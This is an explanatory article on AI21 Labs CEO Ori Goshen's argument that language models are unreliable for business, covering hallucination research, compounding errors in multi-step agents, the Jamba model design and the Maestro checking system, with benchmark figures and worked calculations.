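# Ori Goshen of AI21 Labs on the reliability of language models and AI in companies

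## Ori Goshen and AI21 Labs

Ori Goshen is an Israeli software entrepreneur. In 2017 he founded AI21 Labs, a Tel Aviv company that builds AI systems for businesses, with the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Amnon Shashua. He and Shoham were co-CEOs for years. Goshen is now CEO and Shoham chairman, according to AI21's *Our Mission*. The company built an early rival to OpenAI's GPT-3 and later the Jamba models and an agent system called Maestro. In talks, interviews and newspaper columns, Goshen has argued that language models on their own make too many mistakes for work where mistakes are expensive, and that companies need systems that plan the work, check the results and correct them.

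A language model, often called an LLM (large language model), is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to write and answer questions. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, if a purchasing manager asks a model to summarise a forty-page supply contract, the summary may be clear and well organised but mention a right to cancel on sixty days' notice that isn't in the contract.

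Reliability means how consistently a system gives correct results over repeated runs and varied inputs, as distinct from its best performance. A model that summarises nineteen contracts flawlessly and adds a fictitious clause to the twentieth will do well in a demonstration. In a legal department it may save very little time, because nobody knows in advance which summary is wrong and somebody has to check them all. Errors can do more harm with an AI agent, in which a model chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal, usually with tools. An agent with the same contract might draft a cancellation letter under the fictitious clause and email it to the supplier.

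### From telecoms software to AI21

In *Founder Story* (2025), an interview with Pitango, one of AI21's earliest investors, Goshen said he grew up in Kfar Saba as the youngest in a family of electrical engineers. He had his first computer at four and was building websites for other businesses by 16. He described his service in the Israeli army's Intelligence Corps as the turning point. He said lives depended on the software his unit wrote, and he recalled finishing a project in two weeks that others had expected to take two years. Barak Lenz, a colleague on that project, later became AI21's chief technology officer.

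In 2007 he joined Fring, a start-up whose phone app offered free calls and messages over the internet and grew to 40 million users. Walden Catalyst's *Founder Spotlight*, a profile from another AI21 investor, wrongly credits him with founding and selling Fring. He co-founded Crowdx in 2009 and was its chief technology officer, with Gil Friedlander as chief executive and Amit Lubovsky in charge of business development. Crowdx collected data from people's phones to show mobile operators what service their customers were getting. It had raised $4 million by May 2016, when Cellwize, a Tel Aviv firm selling network-optimisation software, bought it. Globes' *Cellwize acquires crowdsourcing solution co CrowdX* (2016) put the price at several million dollars and concluded that the investors had made no great return. Voicebot's *Ori Goshen CEO of AI21 Labs on WordTune* (2023) lists other posts, including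 founder and head of research and development at Tawkon and entrepreneur-in-residence at Cisco.

None of this was AI research. "Yoav and Amnon are scientists and I'm not," Goshen told Walden Catalyst. He said the other two were more involved in the science, while all three were equally involved in the company. Shoham is a professor emeritus at Stanford and a former principal scientist at Google who had already sold several start-ups. Shashua is a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and co-founded Mobileye, the driving-technology company that Intel bought for $15.3 billion. He chaired AI21 until 2026, when he told the company that he was leaving it and its board, according to CTech's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*.

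The two co-CEOs seem to have divided their work along the same line. In 2023 Shoham told the technology site VentureBeat that he was spending more and more of his time on the technology. Goshen sounds like the one who focuses on the product. In Amplify Partners' *How AI21 Labs Builds Frontier Models For The Enterprise* (2025), he used an AI21 phrase, "product algorithm fit", for finding a product that makes an algorithm's abilities useful to a customer.

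Goshen says the three founders began with a technical idea and no particular problem to solve. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had become very good at recognising patterns, but they believed that pattern recognition would never be enough. They wanted to combine it with rules-based logic, an approach called neurosymbolic AI, so that their systems could also reason. They chose to work on language when most of the field was excited about computer vision. Goshen told Pitango that there was no market for what they were making, so "we had to invent one".

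### The products and who paid for them

The market they invented was for help with writing. AI21 launched Wordtune in October 2020. It suggests ways to rephrase a sentence to make it shorter, longer, more formal or more casual. A companion product, Wordtune Read, summarises long documents. By 2022 the two had more than 3 million users, including students, journalists and people writing in English as a second language. In 2023 Shoham told VentureBeat that Wordtune's adoption and revenue were "just off the charts". But AI21 stopped developing it in April 2025. CTech's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* treats that decision as the first visible sign of the company's later troubles.

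Jurassic-1, AI21's first model for other people's software, came out in August 2021 together with AI21 Studio, a platform where developers could build on it. The larger version had 178 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and AI21 Labs' *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models* presented it as the largest model yet released for general use by developers. According to VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*, it also had an unusually large vocabulary of about 250,000 items, compared with GPT-3's 50,000, and some of them were whole phrases, such as the name of the Empire State Building. Developers who built custom versions paid according to use. Among the customers AI21 Labs later named, Latitude generated game worlds with the model, Harambee built a chatbot to sign young people up for employment programmes, and Verb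 made a writing tool for authors.

Jurassic-2 followed in March 2023 in three sizes. Goshen told The Times of Israel, in *AI21 Labs rolls out new advanced AI language model to rival OpenAI*, that thousands of applications ran on Jurassic and that AI21 had "hundreds of commercial engagements". Amazon became a customer that spring. Goshen based his claim to be different from OpenAI on the task-specific models that AI21 introduced alongside Jurassic-2, rather than on the general model. Each handled one kind of text task, and businesses could call them from their own software. AI21 (2023) justified this approach in November by arguing that a general-purpose model is a jack of all trades, while a typical company needs only a handful of language tasks and can reuse them across many parts of its business. Shoham told VentureBeat that Jurassic-2 was amazing, but that the task-specific models were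 "what really sells".

AI21 then released the two products that matter most for Goshen's later argument. Jamba, a model that anyone could download, came out in March 2024. It combines two network designs to handle long texts efficiently, and AI21 aimed it at organisations with large volumes of documents. Amazon's cloud service began offering a later version that September. In March 2025, AI21 released Maestro, an orchestration system that decides which models and tools run, in what order, and how to check their results. CTech described its purpose as getting reliable, accurate and affordable agents into businesses. In May 2026, as it laid off most of its staff, AI21 said it had signed Maestro contracts worth tens of millions of dollars with large customers, including the cloud company Nebius.

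Investors paid for much of this. In August 2023 AI21 raised $155 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, more than double its valuation in the previous round, in 2022. Google, Nvidia and Shashua took part, according to CTech's *AI21 Labs riding GenAI wave with $155 million Series C*. In November the venture arms of Intel and Comcast joined, and AI21 announced that it had raised $208 million in the completed round and $336 million since its founding. It has not completed another major round since.

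### How reliability became the message

In 2022 Goshen was still talking mostly about reading and writing. He promised to reimagine both in the Walden Catalyst profile, which appeared soon after April of that year and names Wordtune and Wordtune Read as the company's two core products. He was also pleased with a demonstration that AI21 had built from some 600,000 words by the late US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, which answered questions as she might have. He said such projects showed what AI could do "but also its limitations". But he was excited that the demonstration had inspired people in gaming and film.

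In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, Goshen told Voicebot that the boom in language models had begun with creative uses and was slowly turning towards productivity, which he expected to be the most valuable trend of the next couple of years. When Jurassic-2 came out in March, he said in VentureBeat's *Generative AI LLMs set to enter the Jurassic 2 era* that language models were "magical" but had limitations, and that AI21 existed to bring "more reasoning and more semantics into the statistical approach".

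The word "reliable" entered the company's publicity that summer. AI21 Labs (2023) announced the August funding as money to "bring reliable AI to the enterprise". Three weeks later Goshen appeared on a technology podcast, The MAD Podcast, whose episode *AI21 Labs* (2023) had nearly the same words as its subtitle. The subtitle is therefore better evidence of the company's marketing than of his own thinking. By September 2024 he had given his own view at a conference in Israel. CTech reported him saying that the main reason so few organisations had put generative AI into everyday use was that the technology was "still not reliable enough", and he cited hallucinations and basic errors of logic.

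A sceptic could read this sequence as a company following its customers. ChatGPT made a stand-alone writing assistant look less special, businesses had money to spend, and AI21 could sell them reliability, which OpenAI did not obviously offer. This reading has some support. In *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה*, a Globes interview with Goshen and Shoham, Gilad (2026) counted four changes of business focus at AI21. The founders' accounts of their original purpose have also changed. In 2021 Shoham said that they had set up the company "to fundamentally change and improve the way people read and write". Two years later he said that they had seen it as an enterprise business from the start. In 2025 Goshen dated the turn to enterprise customers to 2020, but AI21 launched Wordtune that year, and the 2022 profile named two writing and reading aids as its core products.

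The technical idea, however, predates the sales pitch. In 2021 Shoham was already saying that language AI needed more than pattern recognition. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, AI21 announced a design called MRKL (pronounced "miracle"), which connected language models to outside sources of knowledge and to separate reasoning programs for tasks that neural networks handle badly. Maestro follows the same line of thought. It would therefore be unfair to say that Goshen discovered the unreliability of language models when it became profitable. The changes between 2022 and 2024 were in how prominently he spoke about the problem and to whom.

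Goshen has a commercial interest in being believed, because AI21 sells the remedy he recommends. The company has also sponsored some of the platforms on which he has made his case, including the episode of Emerj's business podcast (2023) in which he discussed profitable uses of generative AI. His statements about how well AI21's products work therefore need independent support, though his commercial interest does not make him wrong about language models.

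### Goshen's words and Shoham's

Quotations from the two co-CEOs are easy to mix up because headline writers tended to shorten their shared title. CTech's *AI21 Labs*, an index of the outlet's coverage, includes a September 2024 headline in which "AI21 Labs CEO" means Goshen and a January 2024 headline in which "AI21 CEO" means Shoham. Shoham is also quoted more often on unreliability, and his lines are more memorable.

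The best known of them comes from the 2023 VentureBeat interview, and a hurried reader looking for an AI21 co-founder's views could easily credit it to Goshen. Shoham said there that in a business, a system that is brilliant 95% of the time and produces garbage the other 5% leaves you "dead in the water". He made the same point in *Yoav Shoham*, an interview with Globes. That interview also traces the phrase "prompt and pray", for the way organisations use AI and hope for a good answer, to an article he wrote in Fortune. Shoham also made the widely circulated complaint in July 2025 that the industry was stretching the word "agent" until it meant nothing.

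There is less material from Goshen himself. Besides the interviews and the 2024 conference talk, it includes three columns he wrote for CTech: one in February 2024 predicting more accurate and better supervised AI, *A future beyond models* in December 2024, and *From hype to maturity* in February 2025.

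## Why he says language models are unreliable

Goshen explained his view most fully in late 2024, first at a conference run by the Israeli newspaper Calcalist and then in a column for CTech, its English-language site. He named hallucination, errors of logic and arithmetic, answers without explanations, missing or outdated company knowledge, and a general instability that he attributed to the models' statistical nature. In 2025 he added that small errors multiply when a job has many steps. These problems have different causes, and some of his criticisms remain much more valid than others.

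### Hallucination

He was talking about hallucination well before that conference. In July 2023, AI21 launched Contextual Answers, a product that answers questions from a company's own documents. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported his view that companies still needed to prevent hallucinations even though early fears about AI were fading.

The usual explanation is that a language model predicts likely text, and likely text is sometimes false. Lazzaro (2023) gave business readers this explanation in *Generative A.I.'s hallucination problem has companies contemplating*. For example, if many supply contracts allow cancellation on sixty days' notice, a model may include that right in its summary of a contract that has no such clause. Experts disagreed about how far the problem could be fixed. Lazzaro quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who said "This isn't fixable", and reported that OpenAI's chief executive,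 Sam Altman, expected the problem to ease with time.

In a later and more exact account, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech traced the problem to two stages of a model's development. In the first stage, the model learns from a huge body of text, and some facts in it follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, for example, whereas spelling has rules. They calculated that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

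The later stage should correct this, but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests get models that guess. If the tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's average score only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right.

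OpenAI reported that on a test of short factual questions, its older o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer about half the questions.

This research supports Goshen's claim that hallucination comes from the way models work and isn't a temporary bug. It gives less support to his conclusion that the fix must come from outside the model, because developers can remove many false answers by changing what they reward. However, a model that declines half the questions will disappoint a company that wants answers.

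### Arithmetic, explanations and company knowledge

Goshen's example of a basic error was multiplication. Calcalist's *Not just another scaled-up model* quotes him telling the conference that models get such sums wrong "even though they're presented as correct". Long multiplication is hard for a model that answers at once because it has to write the leftmost digit first, before it has worked out the carries that determine it, whereas people work from right to left and carry digits as they go. The model's training text also contains very few of the possible pairs of long numbers, so it can't rely on memory.

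The example is now out of date. Current models can write out the intermediate steps before they answer, or write and run a short program, and they can do mathematics far harder than multiplication. AI21 itself had connected a language model to a calculator in its MRKL design two years before the talk, so Goshen must have known that this fault could be fixed. What remains of his complaint is that a model writes wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones, so readers can't tell from the tone that an answer is wrong.

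He also complained about a lack of transparency. In industries where errors are expensive, he said, people expect a system to explain its answers clearly. A model computes each word through billions of arithmetic operations, none of which a loan officer could write in a file as a reason. If the loan officer asks the model why it recommended refusing a loan, it generates more text by the same process. That explanation may be sensible but have little to do with how the model reached its recommendation. Models that write out their reasoning before answering give an auditor more to read, but that reasoning can also omit something that influenced the answer.

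In his December column, *A future beyond models*, Goshen also wrote that models have limited knowledge, struggle with broader context and may not keep up with an organisation's information in real time. A model learns nothing from training after it ends, and the training text seldom includes a company's private files. If a buyer asks for the current price of a part, a model without the price list can only produce a plausible price. This is true of every model, however capable, but it's a weak argument that models are unreliable. A new employee without the list would have the same difficulty, and the remedy is to supply it.

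### "Probabilistic by nature"

Underneath these complaints is a more general claim. In the December column Goshen called models "inherently unstable" because they are "fundamentally statistical". He was blunter in March 2025 on theCUBE, a technology interview programme, where he called them "probabilistic by nature" and said that they were sometimes brilliant and at other times "as dumb as nail". (Shoham told Globes in the same month that AI could be "as dumb as a rock".)

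At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and the software usually picks one partly at random. A different pick early on can change the rest of the answer. Small changes in the wording of a question also shift the probabilities, so two employees who ask the same thing in slightly different words may get different answers.

But Goshen is too quick to conclude that language models are unreliable because they are statistical. Developers can turn off most of the randomness, and the model will then give nearly the same answer to the same question every time, even if the answer is wrong. A statistical system can also be extremely accurate if the probability of a wrong choice is small enough. A company needs to know how often the system fails on its work and how much each failure costs. Goshen came closer to this point later in the interview, when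 he said that for some uses 85% accuracy "is just not good enough".

An ordinary test score can't show how unstable a model is. Suppose a company asks a model 100 questions, ten times each in slightly different words, and 960 of the 1,000 answers are right. The 40 wrong answers might come from four questions that the model gets wrong every time, or from 40 questions that it gets wrong once in ten tries. A test that asks each question only once would give a score of about 96% in either case.

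A model that always fails on the same four questions is fairly easy to manage, because the company can find those questions and give them to a person. Scattered errors are harder to manage, because the model may get any of 40 questions wrong on a given day. If a question counted as passed only when all ten answers were right, the predictable model would score 96% and the erratic one 60%. Goshen's complaint is about erratic models, and a company that needs reliability should ask for this stricter score.

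Even a consistency score counts all mistakes equally. Marc Brooker, an Amazon engineer who writes at brooker.co.za (2026), wants benchmarks to record how severe each failure is. He criticises a common measure, pass@10, which gives credit if any of ten attempts succeeds. A buyer learns little from that if the other nine contained serious errors that were hard to notice. Goshen's examples from healthcare and banking, in his February 2025 post *Accuracy at Scale*, depend on the same distinction, since a bank can tolerate many clumsy sentences but very few wrong balances.

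### How errors compound

By 2025 Goshen had moved his emphasis from single answers to long tasks. In *From hype to maturity*, he wrote that models excel at individual tasks but struggle with multi-step operations. He developed the point that July in a talk at the RAISE Summit, a business conference in Paris. According to the organiser's summary, he argued that accuracy on a single step isn't enough, because a chain of steps amplifies errors. A summary of *AI all the work*, AI21 Labs' post about the talk, gives the accuracy on single tasks as about 90%.

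Neither summary shows how that figure affects a task with several steps. If each step has a probability *p* of being right, and an error in one step doesn't affect the others, the probability that all *n* steps are right is *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.9, a five-step task succeeds 59% of the time and a ten-step task 35% of the time. To get ten steps right 90% of the time, a system needs about 99% accuracy on each.

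| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

The agent that handles a supply contract has to find the right contract, check for amendments, read the notice period, compare it with today's date, draft a letter and send it to the right person. A manager who tested each step separately might be satisfied with 90% accuracy on each and then be surprised at how many letters were wrong.

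The same table also supports an argument against Goshen. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises success over ten steps from 35% to 90%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) makes the same point, that small gains on single steps can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. The compounding argument is therefore strong for a model at 90% but much weaker for its successors.

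The simple calculation also rests on assumptions that often fail. One is that errors don't cluster. They may, and then the calculation is too pessimistic. An agent might get every step wrong on the one contract in ten that is a bad scan, but make no mistakes on the other nine. Its accuracy per step would still be 90%, but it would complete 90% of the contracts correctly, rather than the 35% the calculation gives.

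Sinha and colleagues found another kind of dependence, in which models became more likely to make mistakes when the text in front of them already contained their own earlier mistakes. This doesn't reduce the number of flawless runs, because a run with one error is already flawed, but it makes a bad run worse and recovery harder.

The simple calculation leaves out recovery from errors. If a check catches 80% of the errors and the agent then repeats the step, again with a 90% chance of success, accuracy per step rises to about 97%, and success over ten steps rises from 35% to about 75%. Goshen would welcome this result, since AI21 sells a system that does such checking. But the check need not come from a separate product, because a model can also reread its work, run a test or notice that a file is missing.

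Finally, some errors are harmless. If the agent misreads the name of a contract's signatory and never uses it, the letter is still correct. If half of all errors are like this, a step that is 90% accurate is effectively 95% accurate, and all ten steps succeed about 60% of the time.

Measurements of real agents offer some support for this pattern. The evaluation group METR timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks and recorded how often AI agents completed them. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) found that the results fitted a very simple rule quite well, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Goshen makes the same argument about steps rather than minutes. Under Ord's rule, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete 90% of nine-minute tasks,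 and 99% only of tasks shorter than a minute. The task lengths reported in headlines may therefore be a poor guide to the length of task a bank can safely give an agent.

The length of those tasks has grown very quickly, though. By late 2026 agents often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such a job can involve hundreds of steps, and an agent that got each step right 90% of the time and couldn't recover from errors would almost never finish one. So in software, either the steps are much more accurate than Goshen's figure or agents repair many of their own errors, and probably both. Programming is a favourable case because a mistake is easy to notice when it stops the program from running. An invented clause in a contract summary is easier to miss, so his argument is stronger for that kind of work.

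Shoham doubted that better reasoning inside the model would be enough. In an opinion piece for Fortune (2025), he described reasoning models as language models that developers train further to produce longer chains of predictions, in the hope that the chains will amount to sound reasoning. He concluded that they had value but "ultimately aren't the answer". Progress since then makes that conclusion look too dismissive, at least on tasks where a computer can check the result.

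For office work more broadly, Fortune (2026) reported on an MIT study that estimated that success rates on text-based tasks were rising by up to 11 percentage points a year. The researchers expected most models to manage 80% to 95% of such tasks by 2029, but only to a "minimally sufficient" standard. They said widespread automation might still be some distance away where there is little tolerance for errors. This forecast is the most direct outside support for Goshen's view of costly mistakes, but it dates from April 2026 and the field has moved fast since.

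### AGI and unrealistic expectations

Goshen has said very little in public about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically useful work at least as well as people. No known quotation from him addresses whether or when it will arrive. The closest is a paraphrase in Summify's *Reliability Is the Bottleneck for Agents*, a machine-written summary of a talk he gave in New York. According to the summary, AI21's aim was "organizational intelligence", meaning systems that understand how work gets done inside a company, rather than AGI or superintelligence. That is a business goal and doesn't show what he thinks is possible. Shoham went further in *Stop Prompting and Praying*, calling AGI a distraction from what AI can do now.

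Others had argued that language models are unreliable before Goshen did. In *Generative A.I. is fun. Just don't assume it will lead to AGI*, Kahn (2022) reported the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's warning that language models are good enough to make people think they have human-like abilities, and then fail in completely unexpected ways. Marcus also favoured combining deep learning with rules-based logic, as AI21's founders did. Neither Kahn nor Lazzaro mentions Goshen or AI21.

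Goshen is clearer about inflated expectations. In July 2023, in Voicebot's *AI21 Labs Combats Generative AI Hallucinations With New Contextual Answers API* (2023), he remarked on the "hype – and fear" around generative AI. In his December 2024 column he wrote that expectations of models were "sometimes unrealistic", and that even the most advanced technology might not produce perfect code or a flawless long document on the first attempt. People don't usually manage that either, and he seems to have meant the remark partly as a defence of the technology. Two months later, after the World Economic Forum in Davos, he wrote with some approval that excitement had given way to a demand for results.

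Although he thinks people expect too much of a language model on its own, Goshen has high expectations for the systems that companies will build around it. In the same Davos column, he predicted that agents would become the backbone of business operations and "an economic engine". On theCUBE, he imagined companies building hundreds or thousands of AI applications that would become almost their operating system, and he called his RAISE talk "AI - All The Work!"

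## From a single model to a system that checks its work

Goshen told the 2024 Calcalist conference that companies should look to new model designs that can take in very long texts, such as Jamba, and to systems that combine models with other software. Maestro, AI21's attempt at such a system, followed six months later.

### How Jamba handles long texts

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (word fragments). Most language models use a design called the Transformer, whose attention layers compare each new token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a contract roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also stores a record of every earlier token, called the key-value cache, which grows with the text. Goshen told Amplify Partners that this design doesn't scale well to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

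Mamba, a design that the researchers Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, replaces the growing record with a summary of fixed size. Each Mamba layer updates its summary with every token, but details can get lost. Goshen described Mamba as AI21's own innovation in Calcalist's *AI21 unveils upgraded long-context Jamba models for enterprises*, which gives the company too much credit. AI21's contribution was to combine Mamba with the transformer in a model large enough for commercial use.

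In *Jamba*, Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024) settled on one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Their experiments with small models showed why Jamba needs some attention. On a test of labelling film reviews as positive or negative, a pure Mamba model scored 49, a pure attention model 84 and a mixed model 91. The Mamba model often wrote "Very Good" or "3/10" instead of one of the two permitted labels. A program that accepts only those labels could not use such answers, even though a person would understand them.

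The mixed design saves a lot of cache memory, according to the figures in the first paper and in *Jamba-1.5* (2024), by AI21's Jamba team:

| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Cache for 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | 52 billion | 12 billion | 4GB |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 32GB |
| Jamba-1.5-Large | 398 billion | 94 billion | 9GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 80GB |
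| Mistral Large 2 | 123 billion | 123 billion | 88GB |

Jamba-1.5-Large has 72 layers, but only nine of them use attention and need a cache, which takes up about 1GB per layer. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 attention layers. Jamba also saves computation by using only some of its parameters at a time. Every second layer contains 16 small networks, called experts, and the model picks two of them for each token.

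All 398 billion parameters still have to be in memory, though. At one byte each they take up about 398GB, compared with 70GB for Llama, so Jamba needs more memory when a company processes one long document at a time. It needs less at about five or more such documents at once, because each document needs its own cache but they all share the parameters. Speed is a more general advantage. With 128,000 tokens of text, the first Jamba produced output three times as fast as Mixtral.

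Goshen also told Calcalist that Jamba could process all of *The Lord of the Rings*. The book has roughly 480,000 words, but the released model's 256,000-token context window holds fewer than 200,000 words, or about one of the three volumes.

### Whether Jamba hallucinates less

At the conference, Goshen said that Jamba "generates fewer hallucinations", according to Calcalist, which didn't report what he was comparing it with. Neither Jamba paper measured how often the model hallucinates. The closest test in them is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. The first Jamba scored 46.4 and Mixtral 46.8. Jamba-1.5-Large scored 58.3, behind Llama 3.1 70B at 60.7 but ahead of Mistral Large 2 at 50.4.

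A more relevant test comes from Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software. The company asks models to summarise short documents and counts how many summaries contain unsupported statements. In an April 2025 version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the rate was 2.3% for the later Jamba 1.6 Large, 1.5% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Jamba did reasonably well but had no advantage over ordinary Transformers.

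The best argument for Goshen's claim is indirect. A model that can't find a fact in a long document may invent one, and Jamba handled long documents unusually well for its time. On RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding planted facts in long texts, Jamba-1.5-Large scored 96.7 with 4,000 tokens and 93.9 with 256,000. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 96.5 with 4,000 tokens to 66.6 with 128,000. But the gap nearly vanished on questions about real novels. Jamba did slightly better than Llama on multiple-choice questions (80.4 against 78.2) and slightly worse when it had to write its own answers (34.9 against 36.7).

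The papers therefore support Goshen on efficiency and only weakly on hallucination. The efficiency also came with some loss of general ability. *Long Context Gets Up to Speed*, a review from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Jamba-1.5-Large scored below Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 2 on nearly all of 11 popular benchmarks. AI21 kept working on hallucination. Its January 2026 announcement of Jamba2 promoted the new models' results on grounding, meaning how well answers stick to the supplied text, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Jamba2*.

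### Compound systems

By December 2024 Goshen was putting more weight on the system around the model. In his column that month, he described compound AI systems, which combine models, tools and checking steps instead of relying on one call to one model. In these systems, several models each handle a different part of a task. The systems can also call on search engines, databases and specialised functions, while ordinary software controls the order of the steps, validates results or chooses a strategy. Goshen conceded that such systems aren't necessarily "smarter" than a model on its own, and warned that they are hard to coordinate and that few people have the skills to build them.

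His main example was retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching relevant documents first and having the model answer from them. If the purchasing manager asks about cancellation rights, a RAG system searches the company's files, finds the termination clause and gives it to the model with the question. The model then doesn't have to rely on what supply contracts usually contain. It can still misread the clause, and if the search misses a later amendment, the answer will be wrong even though it is based on a real document.

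*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen et al., 2026) measured how much the search step matters. Its AI agents answered hard research questions using a fixed collection of documents, so the search tool could change while everything else stayed the same. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a better search tool, and it needed fewer searches. As Goshen would expect, changing a component outside the model produced a large gain. But with the same keyword search, Search-R1, a weaker open-source model, answered only 3.86% correctly, so the choice of model mattered far more in this test than the choice of search tool.

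Using several models can help too. The team behind the programming benchmark SWE-bench (2025) had an agent alternate between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 500 software problems. It solved 333, more than with either model alone. Combinations that included Gemini 2.5 Pro brought no particular improvement, so a company can't assume that adding another model will help.

### Fixed chains and models that plan

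In his column after Davos, Goshen contrasted two ways of deciding which steps a compound system takes. In "static chaining", developers fix the steps in advance, which gives them control but little flexibility. The alternative, letting a language model plan the work itself, can work in more situations, but he called it unpredictable and prone to errors without oversight.

A fixed chain for the supply contract might find the document, extract the notice period and draft a letter. It would work on hundreds of ordinary contracts but fail on one whose notice period is in a separate master agreement, because it has no step for checking that agreement. A model that plans its own steps might follow the reference to the master agreement. On another run, it might skip the check for amendments or send the letter before anyone has approved it.

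Goshen wanted a hybrid that plans the sequence of tasks as it goes while people monitor and adjust it. This is sensible, but its reliability depends on how approval is enforced. If the only safeguard is an instruction to wait for approval, the hybrid has the same weakness as the self-planning model. A stronger safeguard is an email program that blocks every message until a manager clicks a button, because the model can then plan freely without being able to send the letter by mistake.

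### One request through Maestro

Suppose the purchasing manager asks Maestro to summarise the contract's cancellation rights, and adds three requirements. The summary must be under 300 words, give a clause number for every right, and mention no right that the contract doesn't contain. When Maestro launched, SiliconANGLE (2025) described it as a system that takes a request and its requirements, considers several ways to carry out the request, and picks the one most likely to succeed. It then checks the output for errors and keeps a log of what it did.

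AI21's *Walkthrough Guide* explains the checking stage, in which Maestro generates a draft and scores it from 0 to 1 on each requirement. The manager's draft might score 1 for length and clause numbers but 0.4 on the last requirement, because it cites clause 14 for a sixty-day cancellation right and clause 14 is about something else. Maestro then revises and rescores the draft until every requirement scores 1 or the budget runs out.

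The user sets that budget to low, medium or high. According to AI21's documentation, the high setting allows several attempts at a fix and runs work in parallel, which takes longer and costs more. A user can specify up to ten requirements and have Maestro run other companies' models, such as GPT-4, Claude or Gemini. Maestro can return a report with the score for each requirement, so the manager can see which ones the summary failed.

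This improves on a bare prompt, but it falls short of the "guaranteed quality" that AI21 (2025) promised in its launch press release. A run can end with requirements unmet because the budget ran out. A perfect score means only that the checker found no problem with the listed requirements. If the manager forgot to rule out invented rights, a summary with a fictitious clause could still score 1 on every requirement. The checker can also make mistakes, because deciding whether clause 14 grants a right to cancel takes judgement, unlike counting words, which a program can do.

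By May 2026, AI21 was describing Maestro mainly as a way to choose among combinations of models, tools, strategies and controls. According to Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*, Maestro predicts the cost and probability of success of different combinations, then runs simulations to find the best one. Ynetnews' *Amnon Shashua's AI firm cuts over 60% of staff* gave the example of a research agent, which has too many possible combinations to test by hand. With five possible models for each of ten steps, there are nearly 10 million.

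The best configuration depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a cheap configuration costs 10 cents a run and succeeds 80% of the time, while an expensive one costs 50 cents and succeeds 95% of the time. If each failure costs $1 to fix, the average total cost per run is 30 cents for the cheap configuration and 55 cents for the expensive one. If each failure costs $100, the averages are $20.10 and $5.50. Comparing total costs is a good way to apply Goshen's point about costly errors, provided the predictions are accurate. But a system has to learn such predictions from runs that somebody has marked right or wrong, and the costliest errors may be too rare to provide many examples.

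*Why Your Agent Needs a Model Combo Optimizer* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, argued that the gap between the best and worst choice of models is far larger than anything providers can save by running their servers more efficiently. This is outside support for Maestro's premise that the choice of models matters, but it isn't evidence that Maestro chooses well.

### How much a checker helps

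In AI21 Labs' account of the RAISE talk, accuracy is 90% per step. How much checking improves this depends on how many errors the checker catches. Suppose again that the system retries once after each error it catches, with a fresh 90% chance of success, and that the checker never flags a correct step. If the checker catches a share *c* of errors, accuracy per step becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × *c* × 0.9.

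| Share of errors caught | Accuracy per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| 30% | 92.7% | 47% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 57% |
| 80% | 97.2% | 75% |
| All | 99% | 90% |

A good checker more than doubles the success rate, but with a poor one the job still fails more than half the time. Real checkers also flag some correct steps as wrong. If the 80% checker does this to one correct step in ten and the system redoes those steps, it will get some of them wrong, and overall success falls from 75% to about 69%.

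The assumption about retries is even more important. If the agent misread a clause because the scan is blurred, it will probably misread it again. If retries succeed only 45% of the time, the 80% checker lifts overall success to just 52%. A second model may help if it makes different mistakes from the first, but both can fail on the same blurred page.

### Maestro's test results

AI21's clearest result comes from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Learn Prompting's *AI21 Labs Introduced Maestro* reports that, by the company's figures, GPT-4o scored about 85% on its own and 91.9% with Maestro. That removes nearly half of the errors. Checking should work best on this kind of test, because the requirements are explicit and easy to verify. IFEval doesn't measure whether the statements in an answer are true.

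AI21 claimed a larger gain in its press release, saying that Maestro raised the accuracy of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by up to 50%. This figure can't describe the IFEval result, because a 50% increase on GPT-4o's score of 85% would take it past 100%. It must come from a harder test or refer to the share of errors removed, and a customer would need to know which.

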